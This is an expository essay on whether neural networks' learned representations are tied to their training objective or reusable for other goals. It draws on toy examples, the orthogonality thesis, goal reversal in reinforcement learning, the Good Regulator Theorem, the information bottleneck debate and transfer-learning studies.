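# Whether learned representations are shaped by the training objective or reusable for other goals

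## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well on a chosen measure. In the process, the network learns to turn each input, such as a picture, a sentence or the state of a game, into internal patterns of activity called representations, or features. Researchers disagree about how far these features depend on the measure used in training. If engineers train a network for one goal and later want it to serve another, perhaps the opposite one, can they keep the features and change only the last step, or do they have to change much earlier steps too?

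The question matters in practice because engineers often reuse trained networks. It also matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because some arguments there depend on the assumption that a system's goal could change while its knowledge of the world stayed the same.

### A network that sorts shapes

A small network might sort pictures into circles and squares. Half the pictures of each shape are red and half are blue, so colour doesn't help distinguish the shapes. The first layer multiplies a picture's pixel values by weights, adds them up, and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that sets negative sums to zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on. If x is the picture, its representation in the second-to-last layer is the list of numbers z = f(x) that the layer produces. The final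 part of the network, a replaceable component called the readout or head, turns z into an answer. For two shapes, the head can be a weighted sum, w·z + b, where a result above zero means "circle" and a result below zero means "square".

Training needs a number to improve. For a sorter like this one, the usual choice is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct shape. This number, the loss, is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The training program shows the network a batch of pictures, computes the average loss L, and works out for each weight how L would change if that weight moved slightly. Then it moves every weight a small step downhill:

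new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂weight

where η is the size of the step. After many thousands of steps the network sorts well. The quantity that training adjusts the network to minimise or maximise is the training objective. In this case the labels name only shapes, so L contains no term for telling red from blue.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran a version of this toy example on real networks. Each of their images showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained standard image networks to classify one property, then checked how well they could still read the other two from the upper layers. Earlier work had left open whether training suppresses properties that the loss does not reward or just ignores them. One theoretical account held that networks compress away whatever the task does not need, but other researchers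 disputed how general this was, and several groups had recovered many irrelevant properties from trained networks.

### Three things that can happen to colour

Suppose the layer before the readout holds two numbers. Let s be +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The three networks below all sort shapes perfectly with the same readout, which takes the sign of the first number.

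| Picture | Network A: (s, 0) | Network B: (s, s × c) | Network C: (s, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Blue circle | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Red square | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Blue square | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

A distinction is a difference between two inputs that a representation keeps, so that some readout could treat them differently. Network A has lost the distinction between red and blue because it produces identical features for a red circle and a blue circle. No readout can tell the two circles apart from those features, however much data it is trained on.

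Network B still encodes the colour, since the product of its two numbers is c, but a weighted sum cannot compute that product. Plotted by those two numbers, the four pictures form a square with the reds at two opposite corners and the blues at the other two, so no straight line separates the colours. A readout with an extra layer of its own could learn the product, given enough examples. In network C the second number is the colour, so a weighted sum will learn it from a handful of pictures.

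A representation is sufficient for a task when it keeps every distinction the task needs. B and C are sufficient for sorting by colour, but A is not. Information is accessible when a simple readout can extract it from few examples, so colour is accessible only in C. Accessibility comes in degrees. If the second number in C were 0.001 × c plus noise, a weighted sum would still be the right kind of readout, but fitting it would take far more examples. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) gives a formal account of which distinctions a family of later tasks requires.

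Two people can seem to disagree about network B when both are right, because they are testing different things. One trains a large readout, recovers the colour, and reports that the information is there. The other fits a weighted sum to twenty pictures and reports that the information isn't usable.

### Two views of what features are

On the first view, good features describe the world, and a description of the world serves many goals. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) present the most ambitious version of this view in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that networks with different objectives and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main reason is that every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few. Networks that must do very many tasks therefore have little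 room to differ from one another. They also expect larger networks to be better at finding the best available solution, and training to favour simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues support the claim with a proof for an idealised world in which each observation corresponds one-to-one to an underlying event. A learner in this world is trained to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. Under mild conditions, the best such learner makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to log [P(a given b) / P(a)], which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The one-to-one correspondence makes this quantity the same for images as for text, so learners of both kinds arrive at the same pattern of similarities. The proof does not cover real captions, which leave out most of what is in a picture.

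For each input in a set, Huh and colleagues list the nearest neighbours in the features of two networks and measure how much the two lists overlap. Among 78 vision models, the ones that did well across a varied set of tasks agreed more with each other. Language models also agreed more with vision models as they got better at language. However, the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or real difference.

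Some of the apparent convergence between networks came from how it was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wider layers can look alike by chance on common measures, and that deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. They shuffled the pairing of inputs to estimate the score unrelated features would get, then corrected for it. After the correction, the convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, but the agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers have no consensus on what the networks are converging to. Two networks can also agree about most neighbours and still differ on the one distinction needed to reuse them for a later task.

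The opposing view is that the loss shapes what a network represents. In the toy example, keeping colour does not lower L, so minimising L does not push any weight to preserve it. Training may even discard colour, since a layer has limited capacity, large weights are often penalised, and colour that leaks into the shape decision makes that decision worse. Layers also work in sequence, so once one layer has merged two inputs, no later layer can distinguish them. The strong version of this view is that a network learns only the distinctions its loss rewards, and that any other information that survives should not be relied on.

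The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that must do well on many tasks, and they grant that a special-purpose system may find shortcuts, or even effective representations with little connection to reality. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) states the condition more exactly, requiring that the training tasks together span the underlying properties of the data. Training on shape alone, for example, does not cover colour. The camps still disagree about how narrow an objective must be before the representation loses information useful for other goals, which only experiments can settle.

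### Why alignment theory cares

Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper on the motives of advanced AI. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence, he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. For example, a brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on an island. The thesis matters because it implies that we can't assume a clever enough machine would work out what is good and then want it.

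This is a claim about possible minds. Bostrom qualifies it (a very simple mind may lack the memory for a very complex goal), and in a footnote he denies that logical possibility would make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. Arbital's article *Orthogonality Thesis* also limits the claim to the existence of at least one suitable agent somewhere in the space of designs, and does not extend it to every architecture. The article also describes a strong form of the thesis, in which pursuing a goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. The supporting argument is a thought experiment in which aliens offer people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble figuring out how to make paperclips, and a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could run the same calculations.

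Even if some paperclip-maker is possible, it doesn't follow that engineers can turn a particular trained system into one by changing one part. That second claim is the practical version of orthogonality, and it depends on what the system's features contain. A short forum piece, *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, similarly recasts the thesis by asking whether developers can realistically build a general intelligence that has a given goal. It answers "so far, no", on the grounds that narrow objectives have produced narrow systems, such as protein-folding models that only fold proteins and chess engines that model nothing beyond the board. Some of its evidence is out of date. It counts understanding images among the failures of language models, but in 2024 Huh and colleagues could already list several models that handled text and images together. The chess example holds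 up better, but it concerns what training from scratch on a narrow objective produces, which is a different problem from changing the goal of a broadly trained system.

At least one alignment proposal depends on that kind of change. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, suggests finding a trained system's internal concept of what people want, finding the internal process that searches for plans, and rewiring the search to aim at the concept. Wentworth assumes that the system has such a concept and that its search process can be given a new target. In the discussion under the post, one objector brought up Stockfish, a chess program. Its search could in principle aim at any goal, such as having as many pawns as possible. But its speed comes from specialised rules of thumb for judging whether a move helps to win. Neither these nor its tables of solved endgames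 would help with the new goal. Someone replied that many rules of thumb depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination. The main disagreement is probably over how much of a system's skill is specific to its goal, like the endgame tables, and how much would be useful for other goals in the same environment.

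### What separability costs

There is a general reason to expect many representations of the endgame-table kind. An agent could, in principle, have three fully separate parts. Its world model would be information from which it can predict the consequences of actions. Its planner would use the world model to predict where different actions lead, and its reward function would rank the results. If the reward function were replaced, the other two parts would serve the new goal without alteration.

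Such an agent has to plan afresh at every step, which takes an enormous amount of computation. Much of reinforcement learning (training by reward) avoids this by storing the results of planning. The network learns directly how valuable a situation is, or which action to take in it. These stored results depend on the reward used in training, so a policy that works well for one reward may be very bad for another.

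An agent trained end to end on reward, with no separate world model, learns about its surroundings only what helps it earn that reward. On this argument, it permanently discards the rest. To be ready for any goal, which is what full separability requires, the agent would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal and give up shortcuts that suit its current task. Full separability is therefore the demanding end of a scale with fixed reflexes at the other end. Real systems fall somewhere in between, and full separability is a poor default assumption.

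This argument seems right about the direction of the pressure, but it doesn't establish how strong the pressure is. A property that the reward doesn't need may take up very little of a large network's capacity, or the network may learn it as a by-product of learning one that the reward does need. Measuring the strength of the pressure requires tests on trained agents.

Another argument, which has circulated on alignment forums, is that for a goal to be inside a system, the system must represent it using concepts it already has. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat, but it can't want a job, because nothing in the worm stands for jobs. Every agent is also smaller than the world around it, so there will always be some goals it can't represent. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) makes a similar objection to Bostrom, who had called the constraints on his thesis weak. It argues that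 limits on memory and processing exclude innumerable goals. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Arbital's strong form, which already makes allowance for goals that are hard to compute. It is harder to answer for the practical version, because Network A has no concept of red and so can't take up the goal of collecting red pictures. *The pointer resolution problem* adds a middle case, in which the concept exists but may be too fuzzy to serve as a target.

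### Reversed goals, new goals and the loss

The strength of each argument depends on how the goal changes. Suppose the toy network guides a machine that scores +1 for picking up a circle and −1 for picking up a square, so that its goal is U(x) = s. The reversed goal, −U(x), is to pick up squares and leave circles. Any features that determine U also determine −U, so flipping the signs in the readout is enough, even in network A. A new goal, such as collecting red pictures, depends on properties that the original objective did not reward. Network C could serve that goal almost at once and network B could with more work, but network A would need retraining.

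When there are more than two options, features learned for one goal may not be enough to pursue the opposite goal. Features good enough to pick the best of thirty chess moves don't necessarily rank the other twenty-nine, so they may not identify the worst. An agent with the opposite goal will also tend to reach situations that were rare in training.

"Changing the goal" is ambiguous because the network does not pursue the loss. The training program computes the loss outside the network and uses it to adjust the weights. After training, the shape sorter runs without it. *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a similar point about agents. Rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens the routines that recognise trash and go after it, but this need not make the agent want reward. The reward therefore doesn't settle what the trained agent pursues, if anything. Some alignment writers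 expect the first very capable systems to have many entangled partial tendencies, with no single component that holds the goal.

Flipping the sign of the loss and retraining shows whether a network can learn the opposite behaviour. To find out whether the network already had a replaceable goal, an experimenter has to intervene on its internal state. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a preliminary attempt to do this in a small agent. The researcher did not find any goal-directed reasoning to redirect, only reflexes tied to particular goals, which could be partly redirected.

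### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory can establish which distinctions a goal requires, but not which ones a given training run kept. To test for those, researchers often train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict some property from a frozen layer. If the probe succeeds, especially with few training examples, that is evidence that the property is accessible. If it fails, the property may be gone or only hard to use, as network B shows.

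In frozen transfer, researchers train a new readout for a new task and hold the rest of the network fixed, so the existing features have to supply the distinctions the task needs. In fine-tuning, they train the whole network further on the new task. Fine-tuning can make network A represent colour again, so good results afterwards are weak evidence that the network already represented it. The number of examples fine-tuning needed is more informative. Experiments that change only the labels, keeping the pictures and the architecture fixed, isolate the effect of the objective. Claims about agents require evidence from agents that researchers trained on one reward and tested on another, or from systems whose goal someone actually reversed.

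## Theory: which distinctions a goal requires

A task with one right answer for each input sorts the inputs into groups that share an answer. If the task is to name shapes, a red circle and a blue circle belong to one group, and a red square and a blue square belong to another. Differences within a group don't matter for the task. Meng and colleagues build their theory of reuse on this idea. They replace the question of whether features can serve another goal with the more exact question of whether that goal separates inputs that the features have merged.

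### Tasks as ways of grouping inputs

Let H be a family of tasks, each of which assigns an answer h(x) to every input x. Two inputs are equivalent for the family if every task gives them the same answer:

x ~ x′ exactly when h(x) = h(x′) for every h in H

The groups of equivalent inputs form what Meng and colleagues call the task-relevant state. It is sufficient for the family because the members of a group share the same right answer on every task. It is also the coarsest sufficient division, since a sufficient representation can split the groups further but can't merge two of them. If a representation supports every task in the family and gives x and x′ identical features, any readout has to treat them alike. Their right answers must then match on every task, which makes x and x′ equivalent.

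With two shapes and two colours, the groups depend on the family as follows:

| Family of tasks | Groups it requires |
|---|---|
| Name the shape | {red circle, blue circle}, {red square, blue square} |
| Name the colour | {red circle, red square}, {blue circle, blue square} |
| Name the shape and pick out red circles | {red circle}, {blue circle}, {red square, blue square} |
| Name the shape and name the colour | {red circle}, {blue circle}, {red square}, {blue square} |

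Meng and colleagues prove in a refinement lemma that adding tasks to a family can split its groups of inputs but never merge them. This is because inputs that agree on every task in the larger family also agree on every task in the smaller one. For example, naming shapes requires two groups, circles and squares. Adding the task of picking out red circles splits the circles, and adding colour naming splits the squares too. A family containing every possible task would put each input in its own group, so only a representation that loses no information about the input could support every task. Anyone who claims that features are reusable therefore has to specify which goals they are reusable for.

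The lemma has an impossibility corollary. If a representation merges two inputs that the family separates, some task in the family has different answers for them, and no readout can get both right. For example, Network A, the shape sorter, merges red and blue, so if the family includes naming colours, no readout can name both correctly.

The corollary concerns exact success. The average error depends on how often the merged inputs occur, and Meng and colleagues give the smallest error that any readout can reach:

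B = average over features of [1 − probability of the likeliest answer given those features]

If the four pictures are equally common, the best guess at colour from network A's features is wrong half the time. But if nine circles in ten are red and nine squares in ten are blue, guessing "red" for circles and "blue" for squares is wrong one time in ten. The features still contain nothing about colour except what shape predicts. A good score on a new task can therefore come from a correlation between the old and new answers, and the score will drop on data where that correlation doesn't hold.

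### Why keeping a distinction may not be enough

The corollary allows readouts of any complexity. When the readout is restricted, a representation with more information can do worse, as an example from Meng and colleagues shows. In terms of the coloured shapes, the task is to separate red circles and blue squares from blue circles and red squares. Network C, whose features are shape and colour, keeps all four pictures apart, but a weighted sum of its two numbers gets at most three of the four right because no straight line separates the two groups. Network B's second number, the product of shape and colour, separates them by itself. Network C does better than Network B at naming colours. How accessible a distinction is therefore depends on the task and the readout as well as on the features.

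Meng and colleagues also study a failure they call a loss of coordinate consistency. Suppose someone flips the sign of the second number in network C's output for some pictures but not others. Anyone who knows which pictures were affected can undo the change, but a readout without that information receives (1, 1) sometimes for a red circle and sometimes for a blue one. Their main theorem generalises the impossibility corollary to cover such cases by showing that a readout can be exactly right only if two inputs with different right answers can never give it the same features.

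They tested this on a frozen network by applying reversible transformations to its features and fitting new readouts from few examples. The readouts scored 0.4096 without a transformation and 0.4099 with a single transformation for all inputs. The score fell to 0.3449 when each input received one of two transformations, 0.2679 with four, 0.1836 with eight, and 0.0154 when the transformation varied from input to input. When the evaluator had each input's transformation and could invert it, the score returned to 0.4096 in every condition.

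The experiment confirms that information recoverable with extra information can still be useless to a shared readout. But the experimenters added the scrambling after training, so the result gives no reason to think that training scrambles features in this way. An ordinary network applies the same weights to every input, and its readout receives the features directly. In that case, as Meng and colleagues note, the coordinate problem disappears for an unrestricted readout, and only merged inputs can prevent exact reuse.

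### Networks with equal scores and different features

The theory defines what a task requires but does not limit what else a network may keep, so two networks could do equally well on the original task and differ in how useful they are for later ones. Meng and colleagues tested this by training nine matched pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories. One network in each pair learned only the original task, while the other had an extra loss term that rewarded it for making a chosen property recoverable from its features. Within pairs, performance on the original task differed by an average of 0.0036. After the researchers froze the networks and fitted new readouts from a few examples, the networks with the extra term scored 0.1718 higher on later tasks.

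Performance on the source task is therefore a poor guide to how well features can be reused. The two networks in each pair had different objectives, so the result doesn't show how much reuse varies under ordinary training. If anything, it supports the view that the loss shapes the features, since adding a term to the loss changed what the features were useful for but barely changed the source score.

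The extra term helped only when the later tasks used the property it protected. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes, all fifteen networks reached perfect validation accuracy on the source task. The researchers then tried 1,004 combinations of new rules and test cases that did not depend on the protected property in the same way. With few examples, networks with the extra term scored 0.0370 lower on average than those without it, and they scored lower in all five training runs. With full data, the gap shrank to 0.0028. The networks apparently still represented the distinctions, but these had become slightly harder to learn from a few examples.

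A further test varied the amount of detail in the extra objective. CIFAR-100 groups its categories into coarse classes, each containing five fine classes. During training, the network had to predict an auxiliary label as well as do its source task. At the lowest level of detail, this label treated the five fine classes as one, and at the highest it distinguished all five. Average reuse on new rules rose with every increase in detail, from 0.2670 to 0.3213 for ResNet-18 and from 0.2811 to 0.3261 for DenseNet-121, both standard image networks. Rewarding finer distinctions made the features more useful, as the theory would suggest. However, the networks at the lowest level still reached more than four-fifths of the top score, and Meng and colleagues warn against interpreting that level as an absence of useful information.

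### What a reversed goal requires

Swapping the two labels of a classifier renames the two groups of pictures but doesn't change which pictures belong together, so the reversed task requires no new distinctions. More generally, if the new answer is a function of the old one, the new task may merge old groups but never has to split one. With ten categories, the goal of always giving a wrong answer also requires no distinctions beyond those between the original ten groups.

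As a control, Meng and colleagues renamed the values of the protected property by a fixed permutation before training. They found no clear difference in reuse, with a gap of 0.0056 and a confidence interval that included zero. The agreement is reassuring but not surprising, because a network's readout is randomly initialised without regard to the names, so permuting them gives the network an equivalent problem.

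Choosing among actions is different, because the original goal may need only the best action while the reversed goal needs the worst. Suppose that an agent has three moves, with these values in two situations:

| | Move a | Move b | Move c | Best move | Worst move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 10 | 3 | 0 | a | c |
| Situation 2 | 10 | 0 | 3 | a | b |

A policy that only has to pick the best move can treat the two situations alike, because a is the best move in both. An agent with the reversed goal has to tell them apart, because it must pick c in situation 1 and b in situation 2. If the features are the same in both situations, no new readout can distinguish them. Storing the value of the best move as well doesn't help, because that value is 10 in both.

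An agent that has merged the two situations can still come close to full reversal if it has learned that a is good and avoids it. If it always plays b and the situations are equally common, it averages 1.5 on the original scale, compared with 0 for perfect reversal and 10 for the original agent. It would look largely reversed to an observer, even though its features lack a distinction that full reversal requires.

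An agent that stores all three values avoids this difficulty. In situation 1, it can negate (10, 3, 0) to get (−10, −3, 0) and pick the move with the largest value, which is c. The same operation picks b in situation 2. Sometimes the original goal forces an agent to keep the necessary distinctions. If the rules occasionally block move a, the agent needs to know the second-best move, which is b in situation 1 and c in situation 2. Because there are only three moves, the best and second-best determine the worst. By the refinement lemma, each such added demand can make the required division finer but never coarser.

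Negating stored values no longer works in general once decisions affect later ones. For example, an agent chooses between two doors and may take one prize from the room it enters. The left room has prizes worth 10 and 0, and the right room has prizes worth 4 and 3. The optimal values are 10 for the left door and 4 for the right, because the agent will take the better prize in either room. Negating them gives −10 and −4, so the agent goes right and takes the 3. But the best plan for the reversed goal is to go left and take the 0.

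The mistake comes from an assumption built into the stored values, which is that the agent will pursue the original goal at every later step. For a reward r, an action a in state s, and a next state s′ with available actions a′, the optimal values in a deterministic problem satisfy

Q(s, a) = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

If W(s, a) is the lowest total reward that the agent could get by taking action a and then pursuing the reversed goal, it satisfies

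W(s, a) = r + min over a′ of W(s′, a′)

The optimal values for the reversed goal are −W, which in general differ from −Q. At the last step, where no choices remain, W and Q both equal the immediate reward, so flipping the sign of Q works, but it can fail at any earlier step.

Reversing the goal may also require distinctions that the stored door values have lost. A door has a value of 10 whether the room behind it holds prizes worth 10 and 0 or prizes worth 10 and 9. The agent can treat these two doors alike under the original goal, but under the reversed goal the difference determines which one to take. An agent whose world model records each room's contents and which door leads there can calculate W from scratch. Only experiments with actual reversals can settle how far real agents resemble this one.

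### The original Good Regulator Theorem

In all these examples, someone listed the tasks in advance. Earlier researchers asked whether controlling a system successfully requires a model of it, which could then serve many purposes. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that it does. They hoped to show that model-making, then considered optional, was compulsory, and even to base a theoretical neurology on the result.

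Their set-up has a system in state S, a regulator that produces an action R, and an outcome Z that S and R together determine. An air-traffic controller, for instance, responds to the positions and fuel levels of aircraft, and the outcome is what happens at the airport. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which indicates how scattered they are:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

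The sum runs over the possible outcomes z, and the entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs. A regulator is optimal if it makes H(Z) as small as possible.

The proof relies on a lemma that, in each state, all the actions an optimal regulator might take lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in some state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could then reduce the entropy of the outcomes by shifting probability towards the action whose outcome is already more common overall, so it wasn't optimal. Since choosing at random between actions with the same outcome has no benefit, the regulator can always use one of them. Its action is then a fixed function of the state, R = h(S), and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

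The proof supports much less than the title claims. Wentworth set out its faults in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). It defines a model so loosely that a device that copies its input to its output counts as one, as would a device that takes the same action in every state, if that action happened to be optimal. Neither device needs to contain any information that could be used to predict the system's behavior. The proof also assumes that the regulator has direct access to the true state, so it doesn't address the problem of inferring the state from incomplete observations.

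Low entropy is also an odd standard of success. If an air-traffic controller crashed every plane in the same way, the outcomes would have zero entropy, just as they would if every plane landed safely. Wentworth treats entropy as a choice rather than an error, but replaces it with expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. Finally, the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and describe those as unnecessarily complex.

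Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the 1970 paper doesn't prove the claim in its title. They point out that artificial life researchers have built many agents that do their tasks apparently without an internal model. They prove instead that, in deterministic systems, an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on the observer's interpretation as much as on the agent. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that an agent's internal state contains anything useful for another goal.

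### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth's version adds conditions until the regulator has to store something that deserves to be called a model. He first separates what the regulator observes, X, from the state of the system, S. If X determines S exactly, the original argument still holds, and the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it first worked out S and then acted on it. It may not actually work out S, since another mechanism could produce the same actions.

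Usually the observation X leaves some doubt about the state S. An ideal reasoner would then assign a probability to each possible state given X. These probabilities, written P(S | X), are called the posterior. The expected utility of an action depends on X only through the posterior, so two observations with the same posterior pose the same decision problem. A regulator without needless variation responds to them in the same way, which makes its action a function of the posterior. This result covers imperfect information, but it still concerns only behaviour.

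To reach a conclusion about the inside of the regulator, Wentworth splits its information into two rounds. It first observes X and stores a summary M. The original observation is then gone. Later it receives Y, which determines the problem it faces, and it chooses R using only M and Y. He makes these assumptions:

- The regulator acts optimally, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
- The information arrives in at least two rounds, and the regulator has to carry what it needs from X until the decision.
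- Memory is costly, so M contains as little information as possible while still allowing optimal choices.
- The later information can pose a rich enough set of problems. For any two observations with different posteriors, at least one possible Y makes different actions optimal.
- The payoff depends on the original observation only through the state of the system.
- There is a unique optimal way of acting. This assumption mainly simplifies the proof, and Wentworth argues that the conclusion survives without it.

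If two observations have the same posterior, they have the same optimal response whatever Y arrives, so they must share a summary, because storing different ones would waste memory. If their posteriors differ, then by the richness assumption some Y calls for different actions. The regulator chooses its action from M and Y, and Y is the same in both cases, so the summaries must differ. Two observations therefore have the same summary exactly when they have the same posterior. This makes M isomorphic to P(S | X), meaning that each determines the other.

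Bets illustrate the richness assumption. Suppose an agent sees a blurred picture of a circle or a square and later has to guess the shape. It needs to remember only which shape was more likely. Now suppose instead that someone will offer it a ticket that pays 100 cents if the shape is a circle, at a price it learns only later. It should refuse a price of 75 cents if its probability for a circle is 0.6, and accept if the probability is 0.9. Because any price is possible, it has to remember the probability itself. If the tickets can be for any of the four coloured shapes, it needs all four probabilities. Those probabilities would also serve someone who wanted to lose every bet, or who cared only about colour.

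Meng and colleagues and Wentworth arrive at a similar principle, that a wider range of possible tasks requires a finer representation. Wentworth's memory assumption also limits how much the representation holds, so his regulator stores only the posterior. Theorems on goal-conditioned agents, which receive their goal as an input, extend this principle to agents that act over many steps.

The limit matters when the goals change unexpectedly. If none of the later problems depends on colour, the richness assumption fails for a state that includes colour. The argument then applies only to shape, and a regulator with minimal memory will drop the rest. So the theorem does not guarantee that agents with narrow training will have a general-purpose world model. Even where the theorem applies, it does not specify the form of the summary. M could store the posterior in a code that no simple readout can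 use, as network B does with colour.

### Why requirements don't settle what training produces

The theorem in Wentworth's post describes a regulator that is already optimal and uses the least possible memory. It doesn't show that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains networks, will find such a regulator. One reader of the post went further than the proof by taking the theorem to imply that neural networks with complex, open-ended training will build and use internal models of their environments.

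A network can keep more information than its goal requires. The loss depends only on the answers, so it is the same for network A, which has lost colour, as for B and C. Which of them training produces must therefore depend on the starting weights, the architecture, the training procedure or any additional penalty. Ordinary training usually includes no direct penalty for storing information, although a penalty on large weights may have a similar effect.

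A network can also keep fewer distinctions than its goal requires, because training rarely reaches perfect performance. Suppose a task depends on colour in only one picture in a thousand. A network that doesn't distinguish red from blue gets at most those pictures wrong, and the gradient from so few errors may be too weak to change it before training ends. Only a network that makes no errors must keep every distinction the goal requires. In real networks, each missing distinction raises the average error, but perhaps only slightly.

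### The claim that training compresses

One influential theory does predict what the training process will keep. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that the goal of deep learning is a trade-off between compression and prediction. They measured both with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the average number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. If X is the input, T the features and Y the right answer, the trade-off is to minimise

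I(X; T) − β × I(T; Y)

where β sets the value of prediction relative to compression. For the coloured shapes, with all four pictures equally common, the features of every network reveal one bit about the answer. Network A's features reveal one bit about the picture, and those of B and C reveal two. Whatever the value of β, A comes out best because it has discarded the colour. If training really optimised this quantity, features would contain only what the training goal needed, and reuse for new goals would be a matter of luck.

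Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported evidence for this in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). In a small network, information about both the input and the answer rose during an initial fitting phase, then information about the input fell during a longer compression phase. They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small sample of the data. They argued that this compression explains why deep networks generalise to examples they haven't seen.

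Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) challenged each part of the account in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They used code supplied by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby to reproduce the original result, in a network whose units used tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on handwritten digits and with other methods of estimating information.

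Saxe and colleagues traced the difference to the way researchers measure information. A network without internal noise turns each input into exact real numbers, so the mutual information between input and features is generally infinite. To get a finite value, researchers divide the range of each unit's activity into bins and treat activities in the same bin as equal. Saxe's team worked through a model with a single hidden unit. As the weights grow from small values, a tanh unit's activity first spreads over more bins, and the measured information rises. Once the weights are large, nearly every activity is close to −1 or 1, so almost all inputs fall into the two end bins and the measured information drops to about one bit. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so its positive activities keep spreading out and the measured information keeps rising.

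The bins are part of the measurement, not the network. Two inputs that produce activities of 0.9991 and 0.9996 fall into one bin, but a later layer with large enough weights could still separate them. The measured loss is therefore closer to a loss of accessibility, and it doesn't establish that the information is gone. It still matters for reuse, because a readout trained on few examples will have difficulty using such small differences.

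Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the other two parts of the theory. When they trained networks with the full data set at every step, which removes the randomness, the tanh networks compressed just as before. Some tanh networks compressed while overfitting, and some networks generalised well without compressing, so at least in these cases compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation.

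One of their experiments, however, bears more directly on reuse, and its result partly favours the opposite side. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the right answer and 70 that contributed only noise. Total information about the input showed no compression. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while information about the relevant ones increased. The fall happened during fitting, with no separate compression phase. Training can therefore suppress particular properties that the task doesn't need, even when total information shows no compression. Whether a shape sorter can be reused to find red pictures depends more on how much information it keeps about colour than on the total.

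Later studies have not produced a simple rule for when compression occurs. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) used measurement methods that adapt to each network's range of activity. They found compression without saturating functions such as tanh, and more of it when training penalised large weights. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites further cases, including ReLU networks whose tasks contained irrelevant information and VGG16, a larger image network. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings to the difficulty of estimating mutual information and calls the debate unresolved. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a different measure, based on the predictive power that inputs have only in combination,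 and reports clear compression phases where the standard measure shows none. A compression phase that appears under only one definition is weak evidence about whether a network keeps a particular distinction.

Chelombiev and colleagues also found that the amount of compression varied greatly between networks that started from different random weights, which makes it hard to predict from the goal alone. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. Research on neural collapse, the tendency of features for the same label to bunch together late in training, examines the final layers more directly.

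## Transfer studies: features trained for one task and used for another

In transfer studies, researchers test reuse directly by training a network on one task, A, and measuring how well its features work for another task, B. In most studies of images, task A uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs labeled with 1,000 categories, such as lynx, volcano and pretzel.

### What each comparison shows

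Researchers train a network on task A, copy some of its lower layers, and put new layers with random weights on top. They then train either the new layers alone (frozen transfer) or every layer (fine-tuning) on task B. For comparison, they also train a network of the same design on B from random weights (training from scratch).

If frozen transfer does as well as training from scratch with plenty of data, the copied features contain the distinctions B needs, in a form the new layers can use. If it does worse, training on A may have discarded a distinction or left it hard to use. The new layers may also have trained poorly on top of layers they weren't originally trained with. Researchers can check for this last problem by copying layers from a network trained on B itself, since that network had the features B needs.

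Comparing fine-tuning with training from scratch shows whether training on task A gave the network a good starting point for learning task B. It can't show that the features needed for B were already there, because fine-tuning can restore a distinction the network had lost. The gap between frozen transfer and fine-tuning is more informative because it measures how much performance on B improves when the features can change.

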